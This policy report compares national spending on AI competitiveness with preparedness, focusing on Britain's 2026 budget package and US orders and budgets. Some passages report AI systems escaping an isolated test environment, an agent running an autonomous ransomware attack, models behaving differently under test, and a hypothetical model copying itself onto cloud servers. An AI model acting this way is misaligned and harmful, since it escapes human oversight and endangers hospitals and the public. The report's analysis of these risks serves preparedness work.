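# Balancing investment in AI competitiveness against preparedness and resilience in national policy

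## What competitiveness investment and preparedness mean

Competitiveness investment is public money and other government support, such as faster permits or guaranteed purchases, meant to strengthen a country's AI industry, computing capacity, talent or adoption. The preparedness track is the part of a national AI policy that covers warning and planning, the response to AI incidents, and society's ability to withstand them. Governments usually spend far more on competitiveness than on preparedness. Officials, researchers and think tanks increasingly debate how governments should divide their effort between the two, and whether both belong in one policy.

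One measure for that debate is the net benefit of AI, which is the gains from the technology minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Competitiveness investment mostly aims to increase the gains, while preparedness mostly aims to reduce the harm.

### What governments hope to gain

More than 60 countries had launched national AI strategies by January 2025, according to *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article in the Singapore civil service journal ETHOS. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United Arab Emirates wants to be an "AI destination" by 2031, and Germany hopes that "AI made in Germany" will become a mark of quality.

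Economic growth is the most common aim of investment in AI competitiveness. Economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or telecommunications, because firms in almost any sector can use it. But the gains may come slowly. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge, notes that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, and argues that AI has not yet been shown to raise growth. Military strength is another aim. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from a Washington security policy think tank, cites AI's potential to transform national defence, speed up science and strengthen economic competitiveness as reasons to want American leadership in AI.

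Many governments also want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Sovereign AI usually means AI models, chips or computing capacity that a country controls itself. The pressure to develop it comes from an uneven market. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign policy institute, describes a United States and China that put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and "middle powers" that struggle to close a widening gap in capacity. Full independence is probably out of reach for most middle powers. The Bennett School essay points out that even a national data network needs traded components, many of which only a few manufacturers can make. A more modest goal is to find and reduce the worst points of exposure.

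A government can invest in AI competitiveness by giving grants to companies and laboratories, or by buying equity stakes, which give the public a share of any profit or loss. It can also build public computing centres that researchers and start-ups can use cheaply, subsidise chip design and manufacture, and pay for university places and retraining.

Other help costs the government little or no cash at the start. Faster planning permits, public land and early connections to the electricity grid can be worth a great deal to a company building a data centre. A government promise to buy also gives a young firm its first large customer, and Vietnam's strategy relies partly on such purchasing. Because this help may never appear in a budget, comparisons of cash totals tend to understate what a government does for its AI industry, and sorting a real package, such as Britain's of October 2026, takes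 some care.

### From a model's release to a hospital's recovery

To illustrate the vocabulary of preparedness, suppose a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) and a criminal group uses it to attack a hospital network. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into five stages: developers build a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it harmfully, an initial harm occurs (here, the criminals get into the network), and a wider impact on patients and staff follows.

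Prevention covers measures that stop a dangerous AI system or use from arising, such as testing before release or limits on development. In this case the company might test whether the model can write working attack code, train it to refuse such requests, and release it in stages. If these measures work, no attack using the model reaches the hospital. But Bernardi and colleagues give reasons not to rely on prevention. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, thieves can steal private weights, and tight restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. The cost of building a given capability also falls quickly. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and within two years another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers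 can build a dangerous capability, so a regulator has more of them to watch.

If prevention fails and the criminals have the model, what happens next depends largely on the hospital and the services around it. Societal resilience is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms from AI. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for cyberattacks that fit a hospital well. A second login step makes stolen passwords less useful. Dividing the network into separate segments can keep an infection in the billing office from reaching intensive care. Offline copies of the records let staff rebuild their systems without paying a ransom. If hospitals report attacks to a qualified body, others can fix the same vulnerability.

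Much of preparedness has little to do with computers. The American Hospital Association asks its members how they would care for patients through 30 days or more without networks, including how doctors would diagnose a stroke while the archive of scans is down. It advises that clinical teams, more than IT departments, should answer these questions.

Incident response is what a government and its partners do from the detection of a harmful AI event until recovery and review. A cyberattack on the University of New Mexico's health system on 26 October 2026 shows what the early hours can look like, though Greig (2026) mentions no role for AI in it. Greig reported in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* that employees received a phone alert telling them to unplug all desktop computers and take their mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi. The health system diverted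 ambulances for about two hours, suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day, notified federal law enforcement, and began bringing systems back late in the afternoon. A ransomware attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center in March 2026 disrupted care for weeks. Two cases cannot show how much of that difference came from preparation, since the attacks may have differed in kind.

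An AI-assisted attack would add work that a hospital cannot do alone. Someone would have to find out which model the criminals used, ask its developer to cut them off, and warn other hospitals that the same method may be used against them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that a state needs to decide well in advance who acts, and with what authority, resources and expertise. They test the point on a harder case, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The state would need to know who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let that agency order a shutdown. This would be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and nobody can readily stop or correct it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness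 and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Preparedness is the work a government does before any of this happens. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), the United Nations definition for all kinds of disaster, covers the knowledge and capacities that let governments, organisations and individuals anticipate, respond to and recover from a disaster. It includes contingency plans, stockpiles, coordination arrangements, training and field exercises. Sending the New Mexico phone alert was response, whereas writing and rehearsing the alert procedure beforehand would be preparedness. In practice, the boundary between the two is not fixed. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, advises organisations to make incident response part of their ordinary management of cyber risk instead of keeping it for emergencies.

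The line between prevention and resilience is also somewhat blurred. A credible threat of prison may stop a criminal from using a model to attack a hospital. Under the definition above, this is prevention because the dangerous use never arises, but Bernardi and colleagues class it as adaptation because it leaves the model and its availability unchanged. The choice affects budget totals, since policing is expensive and could be counted under either heading.

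Dual-purpose spending is meant to both build domestic AI capability and reduce AI risk. For example, a government might pay a local firm to develop AI tools that find security holes in hospital software before criminals do. Bengio and colleagues warn that such tools may also help attackers, so the spending's actual effect on risk needs checking.

### Readiness for harm and readiness to profit

In AI policy, "preparedness" can also mean how well placed a country is to adopt AI and profit from it. This is the sense used in the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, the best-known measure with the word in its name. IMF staff score 174 economies, using data as of 2023, on four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.

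The arithmetic is simple. For each indicator the staff convert a country's value *x* into

(*x* − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value),

which gives the weakest country 0 and the strongest 1. They average the indicators within each dimension, and then average the four dimensions. The indicators include broadband subscriptions, the reliability of the post, science and engineering graduates, tariffs, research spending, and how well the law adapts to digital business. A few have some bearing on resilience, among them the share of people with social protection and the number of secure internet servers. But no indicator records whether a government has a plan for an AI incident, whether an agency would lead the response, or whether anybody has held an exercise.

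The index does what the IMF built it to do. Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, presented it as a help to policymakers who want the gains from AI to reach everyone. Readers go wrong when they take a high score as a sign of safety. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, lists Singapore at 0.80, Denmark at 0.78 and the United States at 0.77, with China 31st at 0.63. Yet according to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, the United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but the organisation says that "reporting is not response". China, despite its lower score, named AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its National Emergency Response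 Plan of February 2025, as Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler noted in The Strategist. The index could not have picked this up, although a place in a national plan does not prove that the response would work.

### Why markets underfund preparedness

Economists would point to two market failures to explain why private companies that voluntarily invest enormous sums in AI would not also pay for protection against its harms.

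An AI developer bears only part of the harm its product can cause. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $30 million in expected damage to society, but only $5 million of that damage would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that considers only its own finances will leave the safeguard out, and society will forgo a net gain of $20 million. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks and have limited incentive to invest in resilience.

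The other fault is that much protection benefits people who did not pay for it. Imagine a warning service that costs $10 million a year and saves each of 200 hospitals $100,000, or $20 million in total. No single hospital would buy the service, and each would prefer to let the others pay, because a warning soon reaches everyone. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies. Speed brings them market share, while the benefits of standby capacity and agreed emergency procedures spread across society. Mengesha also argues that companies have a reason to stay vague about when they would stop a release, since publishing a rule would weaken their position with regulators and rivals.

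The sums that Bengio and colleagues collected follow this pattern. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, and Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI alone came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation pledged a much larger sum than those two funders, $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the money is meant to support.

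Organizations already have some incentive to prepare. A hospital suffers directly when its network goes down, so it will buy some protection, and a developer known for causing disasters will lose business. Governments can also use liability law and insurance to make companies bear the costs of harm they cause, with little public spending. Public bodies do not always choose well, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a government without a clear procedure tends to react to whichever risk is in the news. So the two market faults are a reason for public action on preparedness, but they do not show how large the budget should be or that every measure deserves money.

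### Pairing, and the state of AI in late 2026

A government can plan AI competitiveness investment and preparedness spending together, an approach called pairing. In weak pairing, both appear in one plan but keep separate budgets. In strong pairing, the funding of one depends on the other, for example through a rule that reserves a share of each AI investment for preparedness.

The decision has become more urgent as AI has improved. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer half an hour. A year earlier, they could do so only for tasks that take less than ten minutes. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

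Criminals have begun to use the same skills. In July 2026, The HIPAA Journal's *AI Agent Conducts First Fully Autonomous Ransomware Attack* described a case, identified by the security company Sysdig, in which an AI agent exploited a weakness, stole credentials, moved through a network and encrypted files without human involvement. The American Hospital Association (2026) lists autonomous AI attacks among its top three cyber risks for the year. A 2026 study cited by the Journal of AHIMA, a health information periodical, found that in-hospital mortality rose by 34 to 38 percent among patients already admitted at the time of a ransomware attack.

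Checking whether prevention works has become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of an isolated testing environment and onto the internet, which Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS call the first publicly known incident of its kind. Emergency arrangements for nuclear safety and pandemic control developed over decades, often after accidents and outbreaks. Mengesha doubts that AI will allow that kind of learning, because the harms may be larger and the time to respond shorter.

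## Telling the two kinds of spending apart: Britain's 2026 budget

On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, the British government announced a package of AI spending for both competitiveness and preparedness. John Healey, the Chancellor (finance minister), offered money for testing AI models, defending computer networks and detecting dangerous pathogens, as well as for AI start-ups and chip designers. Journalists described the package very differently. Dunya News (2026) called the whole sum security funding in its headline, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, while Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, covered an enlarged version for the London newspaper City AM under a headline about boosting British tech firms.

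### What the package contains

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under AI security. A National AI Biosecurity Initiative will fund disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will get more funding. A National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks, and a new vulnerability centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

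Most of the other items help British industry. The Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in promising British AI companies, will expand into robotics and other "physical AI". A procurement scheme gives young firms their first public contracts. Partnerships with regional mayors will support local businesses and teach workers AI skills.

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totals the itemised sums at £621 million, a figure the government never presented. The addition is correct, and the four security sums match the Treasury's text. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, gives the same amounts for the fund, the procurement scheme, the partnerships, the chip academy and the economics institute.

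| Item | £ million | Period |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative (laboratory 100, surveillance and countermeasures 65) | 165 | unspecified |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | unspecified |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | unspecified |
| National Cyber Shield (including a challenge fund of 25) | 60 | unspecified |
| **Security items** | **415** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | unspecified |
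| Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme | 60 | unspecified |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | unspecified |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | three years |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | unspecified |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | unspecified |
| **Other items** | **206** | |
| **Total** | **621** | |
| Outside the total: research on AI and jobs | 10 | every year |
| New on 28 October: National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | unspecified |
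| New on 28 October: cyber security in public services | 24 | unspecified |

The two items Healey added on Budget day fit the preparedness track better than almost anything in the original list. Koopman reported that the National Agentic Security Unit will watch for AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. The £24 million will go to hospitals, schools and local authorities, so it is the item most likely to help a hospital protect its records from criminals. Koopman put the enlarged package at more than £700 million. The sums above total £685 million without the jobs research, and two or more years of that research would account for the difference.

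### How one policy yields several shares

Under the Treasury's own headings, security accounts for £415 million of the £621 million, or 67 percent. Including the Budget-day items raises the share to 70 percent (£479 million of £685 million). An executive quoted in *Autumn Budget 2026* (Callegari, 2026) could therefore fairly describe the spending on AI safety and security as half a billion pounds.

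Two of the security items also look like industrial support. The £25 million challenge fund is for British AI and cyber security innovators, and the £100 million laboratory will build up British research and bring in Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences. Counting both as industrial support leaves £290 million of the £621 million, or 47 percent, for security. People who object that security money turns into industrial subsidy have items like these in mind.

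The security share falls much further if the total includes the earlier £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which the government published in June 2026. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* treats it as the country's plan for AI sovereignty. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million of the plan pays for a national AI supercomputer. That sum includes £400 million for advanced chips, of which £150 million is an advance commitment to buy novel designs from start-ups and British firms. The state-owned British Business Bank will also put up to £150 million into a fund for hardware companies. Including the Hardware Plan brings the total to £1,721 million and the security share down to 24 percent, or 17 percent if the laboratory and the challenge fund count as industrial support.

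The two announcements may overlap. October's chip design academy, for example, could be funded by the Hardware Plan. But subtracting its £18 million from the total leaves the share at 24 percent, and even if all £206 million of October's non-security items came from the earlier plan, the share would only reach 27 percent. The overlap therefore affects the share much less than the decision to include the plan.

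The 67 percent describes how Healey divided one batch of money, while the 24 percent is closer to how the government divided what it announced between June and October. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government set aside £2 billion in June 2025 to carry out its AI Opportunities Action Plan, the main programme for building up the British AI industry. The AI Security Institute received £240 million of that, an even lower share of 12 percent. The October package therefore favours security partly because it adds to a budget that heavily favoured competitiveness.

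These totals cover what the government announced as AI policy. They leave out ordinary spending that would matter in an AI incident, such as hospital back-ups or police work on cybercrime, so they are an imperfect measure of what it spends on preparedness.

### Hard cases

The AI Security Institute is hard to classify because its work can serve both prevention and preparedness. Testing a model before release is prevention, but the same tests can help hospitals, banks and the police prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do. The Treasury mentions testing, research and technical standards as purposes of the £120 million but doesn't divide the money between them. If all of it counts as prevention, the preparedness share of the £621 million drops to 48 percent, and to 27 percent if the laboratory and the challenge fund are also excluded. A government could spend generously on "security"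 that is mostly prevention and still have little in place for when prevention fails.

Ministers defend domestic chip design partly on security grounds. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in the Treasury's announcement that Britain cannot rely entirely on technology built overseas. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports a more modest version of this argument, in which sovereignty means having enough leverage to make one's own choices, not owning every layer of the technology. The argument has some merit, because a country that runs its courts and banks on foreign AI could suffer badly if a supplier failed or a foreign government cut it off. But the academy for chip designers still belongs with competitiveness spending, because the preparedness track deals mainly with harm that AI causes, not with losing access to it, and the academy would take years to affect either risk.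 Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that businesses can already gain considerable control by using open-weight models and by designing systems that can move between providers. Paying a hospital to keep a second provider ready would be resilience spending, even if both providers were foreign.

AI-driven cyber defence is the clearest example of dual-purpose spending. One way to separate its industrial value from its protective value is to ask whether the government would still want the item if a foreign firm supplied it. The government would presumably want to find vulnerabilities in its power stations whoever wrote the software, so most of the vulnerability centre's £70 million is preparedness spending. The challenge fund exists to support British innovators, so at least part of its value to the government is industrial. This test is less reliable when a foreign supplier would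 be a security risk, as it might be for a tool with access to every weakness in the national grid.

Spending on national security is also easy to mistake for spending on AI preparedness. In November the Sovereign AI Fund and a separate government fund for national security invested in Agon, a British company that makes autonomous defence systems (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026). The investment may well strengthen British defence, but a better autonomous weapon or vehicle does not by itself make society safer from AI accidents or misuse, and it may add risks of its own. Without evidence that the investment makes AI accidents or misuse less harmful or less likely, it counts as competitiveness spending with a military aim.

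Research on jobs is also hard to classify. The Treasury wants the £10 million a year of research to show how AI will reshape work and how Britain needs to prepare. EconoTimes left that money out of the £621 million and placed the AI Economics Institute's £23 million among the non-security items. Mass unemployment would be one of the larger shocks AI could cause, so studying it in advance is warning and planning, even though nobody would call it security. If the institute's £23 million and three years of the annual research both count as preparedness, the share rises to 72 percent (468 of 651). But the research does not pay for retraining, so it prepares the country only if a later government acts on the findings.

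EconoTimes reports that OpenAI will also contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to relevant models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Neither is giving a cash grant. Credits resemble vouchers for a company's own services, and supplying £100 million of them probably costs the company less than that, though they may still be very useful to biosecurity researchers. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) notes that the laboratory will be an independent non-profit, so the companies are not paying the government either. Adding the full £200 million to both the security spending and the total would raise the security share to 75 percent without any extra public spending. It would also be odd to count the credits towards sovereign AI, because a laboratory that builds its methods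 around two American companies' models may find it hard to switch.

### Rules for counting

Giving dual-purpose spending its own column removes much of the confusion. Counting the laboratory and the challenge fund in full under both headings would make the shares add up to more than 100 percent, and assigning each to a single heading would hide a judgement that readers might dispute. With a separate column, the £621 million divides into £290 million for security (47 percent), £125 million for both purposes (20 percent) and £206 million for everything else (33 percent). The security share is therefore between 47 and 67 percent, at least as the Treasury understands security.

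A count should also include each pound only once, but it is easy to count the Sovereign AI Fund's £500 million three times. The June 2025 settlement included the money, and a January 2026 progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* mentioned it again. Before the fund's launch in April, the trade magazine Public Sector Executive described a £2.5 billion package that included the same £500 million alongside money for quantum computing. Adding up the three announcements would give £1.5 billion.

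It is also unclear whether all the money in October's package is new. In August the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced the opening of the first contests under a £100 million procurement scheme. Two months later the Treasury listed £60 million for the same scheme. If the £60 million is part of the earlier sum, the new money in the package falls to £561 million and the security share rises to 74 percent. By contrast, the Treasury describes the AI Security Institute's £120 million as additional. If it comes on top of the £240 million from 2025, the institute's funding has grown by half.

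The period each sum covers matters just as much. The £10 million for jobs research is annual, while the £23 million for the economics institute covers three years. If the four security programmes also last three years, their £415 million is worth about £138 million a year, but if they last five, it is worth only £83 million a year. In April, the UK government (2026) did specify a period when it promised £90 million for cyber resilience over three years, or £30 million a year. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), ministers promise that all the Budget's policies are "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031–32. That promise covers how the government will pay for the programmes, but not how quickly each will spend its money.

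Another useful distinction is between grants and investments. When the Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in a company, the public may get its money back, or more, and the same is true of the British Business Bank's £150 million. A grant to a hospital for better back-ups will never return cash, though it may prevent a much larger loss. Treating the two as equal costs probably overstates the net cost of industrial spending.

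The hardest task is classifying money by its effect when only its purpose is known. According to Stan, Narayan said in October that some public bodies had used AI to find 500 previously unknown security flaws. That is encouraging, but attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is repaired. Stan also points out that the Treasury's statement omits when the new cyber tools will come into use and how far they will act without human oversight. For now, most of the £415 million is best described as "intended for security". Classifying it by effect would require figures for repaired flaws, shorter hospital outages or outbreaks that the laboratory detected early.

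Some of the government's effort will not show up in any such count of spending, because new legal powers can matter a great deal and cost little. Two weeks before the package, ministers announced changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to AI incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

### The Treasury's reasons and the critics' replies

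The Treasury justified the security money largely on economic grounds. It argued that Britain will benefit economically from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. In its view, protection gives investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourages firms and public services to adopt AI. Koopman reported that the Treasury cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade.

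The industrial money also had a security justification, since the Treasury expects British chips and AI companies to reduce dependence on other countries. Healey presented the package as an approach that does not leave workers behind. The package is an example of weak pairing because it puts both kinds of spending in one plan but gives each a separate sum.

The loudest British critics wanted more for industry. In September, technology executives called for over £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). In an open letter, they warned that Britain risks losing resilience as well as influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The sum is more than thirty times the itemised October package. If the government spent it and left the security items unchanged, the share going to security would fall to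 2 percent, even though the executives argued for the money in terms of resilience.

UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, complained about the lack of a strategy as well as the lack of money. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the existing schemes but said that "nothing joins them together" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage that it said had affected banks, businesses and courts. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point called piecemeal funding "tactical at best" and wanted the defence budget to include a plan for AI tools that support critical infrastructure (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). Officials might answer that they have begun to address this, since the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*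 describes a move from fragmented activities to a more coherent strategy, though only for hardware.

SC Media UK reports that MPs have also pressed the government, warning that Britain may not be able to rely on its allies for access to critical technologies.

Other critics accepted the emphasis on security and asked what the money would do for ordinary organisations. Nik Kairinos of RAIDS AI told Callegari that businesses need clear guidelines, records of what their AI systems have done, continuous monitoring, and human oversight of autonomous agents. Tarek Nseir of Valliance also asked for clearer guidance. The government has left until next year its consultation on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at its source.

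Most of these critics run or represent technology companies, and some of their proposals would bring those companies business. The head of a facial recognition firm, for instance, told Callegari that leaving facial recognition out of the Budget was a "glaring oversight", because the technology uses AI to strengthen security. The critics may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to check which harm each proposal would reduce, and for whom.

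## How the United States, China and other governments divide their effort

Britain published costs for most of its October package. Other governments seldom publish a list that is so easy to divide between competitiveness and preparedness, and much of their preparedness work takes the form of orders to agencies or duties on companies, which barely show up in a budget. A comparison has to cover what each government funds to make its AI industry competitive, what it funds or orders for preparedness, who is in charge, and whether either effort depends on the other. The American record is especially detailed, partly because Congress debates spending in public.

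### The American plan and the June 2026 order

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security. Much of the help for industry comes in forms that require little government spending, such as quicker permits for data centres, the use of federal land, and diplomatic support for exports of American chips and models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations".

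The plan also has a fairly full list of preparedness measures. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, are to add AI failures to the standards and procedures that incident response teams use. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, is to revise its response playbooks to match. The Department of Homeland Security is to set up a centre where critical infrastructure operators can share warnings about AI threats. CAISI is also to test frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. For biosecurity, institutions that receive federal research money are to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan includes no budget for these measures, so each agency has to use existing money or ask Congress for more.

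The DNA rule is a small example of strong pairing, since a laboratory's research grant would depend on a safeguard. Another condition in the plan could discourage safeguards, because it directs agencies that distribute AI funding to consider a state's AI regulations and limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. A state that passed a strict safety law could therefore lose federal AI money. In December 2025, Trump then issued an executive order against what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly set of state rules.

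In May 2026, Trump postponed signing an order on advanced AI because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Less than two weeks later, in June, he signed a version that was easier on companies. The requested period of early access to advanced models is about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

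Most of the order's final text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber defence. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian government networks, expand services that use AI defensively, and help others get such tools, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could not easily afford them. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members are to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones they find, and decide which to repair first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members of Congress, puts the deadline at 2 July.

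The order provides no new money. The budget office had to check whether existing grant programmes could support work on AI vulnerability detection, and agencies are to carry out the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". This is a cheap way to begin and may work well where an agency mainly lacked instructions or priorities, but it will work less well where an agency lacks staff.

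The rest of the order deals with the models themselves. Officials must design a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorizes a licensing system, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that companies do not have to share anything.

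Early access is mostly prevention, but it can also help preparedness. A utility that is a trusted partner can use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses before criminals get the same help. This depends on companies taking part and on the utility having people who can make the repairs.

### What CAISI and CISA have to spend

CAISI has a large role in American plans but a small budget. According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, Congress instructed that at least $55 million go to NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2026. Of that, "up to" $10 million is for CAISI, with no guaranteed minimum.

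The administration has asked for a good deal more for CAISI in 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, gives an increase of $16.053 million, which would bring CAISI to $27 million and help pay for 34 new AI posts. NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), in a June presentation titled *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI at $11 million now and $28 million under the request. NIST's AI budget would rise by $17 million, of which $0.947 million is for routine adjustments. The higher CAISI total probably includes those adjustments, while the lower one counts only the new programme money.

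About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The administration justifies the whole increase on competitive grounds, saying it expects CAISI to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen the country's market dominance. By the government's own account, CAISI's funding serves both security and competitiveness. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is useful whatever the reason for funding it, but a centre that has to promote American models may find it awkward to publish unfavourable results about them.

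CISA faces a cut many times larger than CAISI's gain. The 2027 proposal would cut the agency's funding by about $707 million, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). The technology news site MeriTalk reports that CISA already has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The White House budget office defends the cut as a return to CISA's "core mission" and accuses the agency of focusing more on censorship than on protecting critical systems.

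Most of CISA's money is not specific to AI, so not all of the proposed $707 million cut would come from AI preparedness. But if just 3 percent of that sum would have gone towards defence against AI-enabled attacks, the loss ($21 million) would exceed CAISI's $16 million gain. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the June order, which relies on CISA to bring defensive tools to hospitals and utilities.

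The US administration seems to favour AI over other research and to rely on private companies for most of the investment. In July the government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, while total federal research funding was set to fall (Kovac, 2026, in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The budget request would reduce the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. It would also end a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers improve their technology. Both are cuts to competitiveness spending, so the budget does not quite show Washington moving money from safety to industry.

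NIST's total funding would fall by 54 percent, from $1,847 million to $854 million. This exaggerates the change, because the 2026 total included $663 million for one-off projects that members of Congress had requested. Without those projects, the reduction is 28 percent.

### The Super Intelligence Force

For most of this period, no single official was responsible for both competitiveness and preparedness in American AI policy. Trump tried to change that on 4 October 2026 by announcing a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that he ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence", which he prefers to "artificial intelligence".

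Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's "Super Intelligence Force". The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

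Trump tasked the group with keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting the interests of all Americans. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the force would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation (Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). The officials who study the dangers have therefore also promised to restrain regulation, one of the usual remedies. This need not weaken preparedness, because governments can buy back-ups and rehearse responses without regulating anyone. It matters more for incident reporting, which works poorly if companies can choose not to report.

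A voluntary agreement was already in place when the task force began. The White House had announced the accord with AI companies on 29 September, and Vance praised the policy of working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Six frontier developers take part, and Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Trump calls the accord "morally binding".

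At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), its subjects are the defence of computer networks and essential infrastructure, biological risks and other dual-use applications of AI, and "model control and accountability". The list covers several of the worst dangers but omits job losses, which are among the more likely shocks. The force has 120 days from the meeting to answer Trump's questions, so its deadline is about 12 February 2027.

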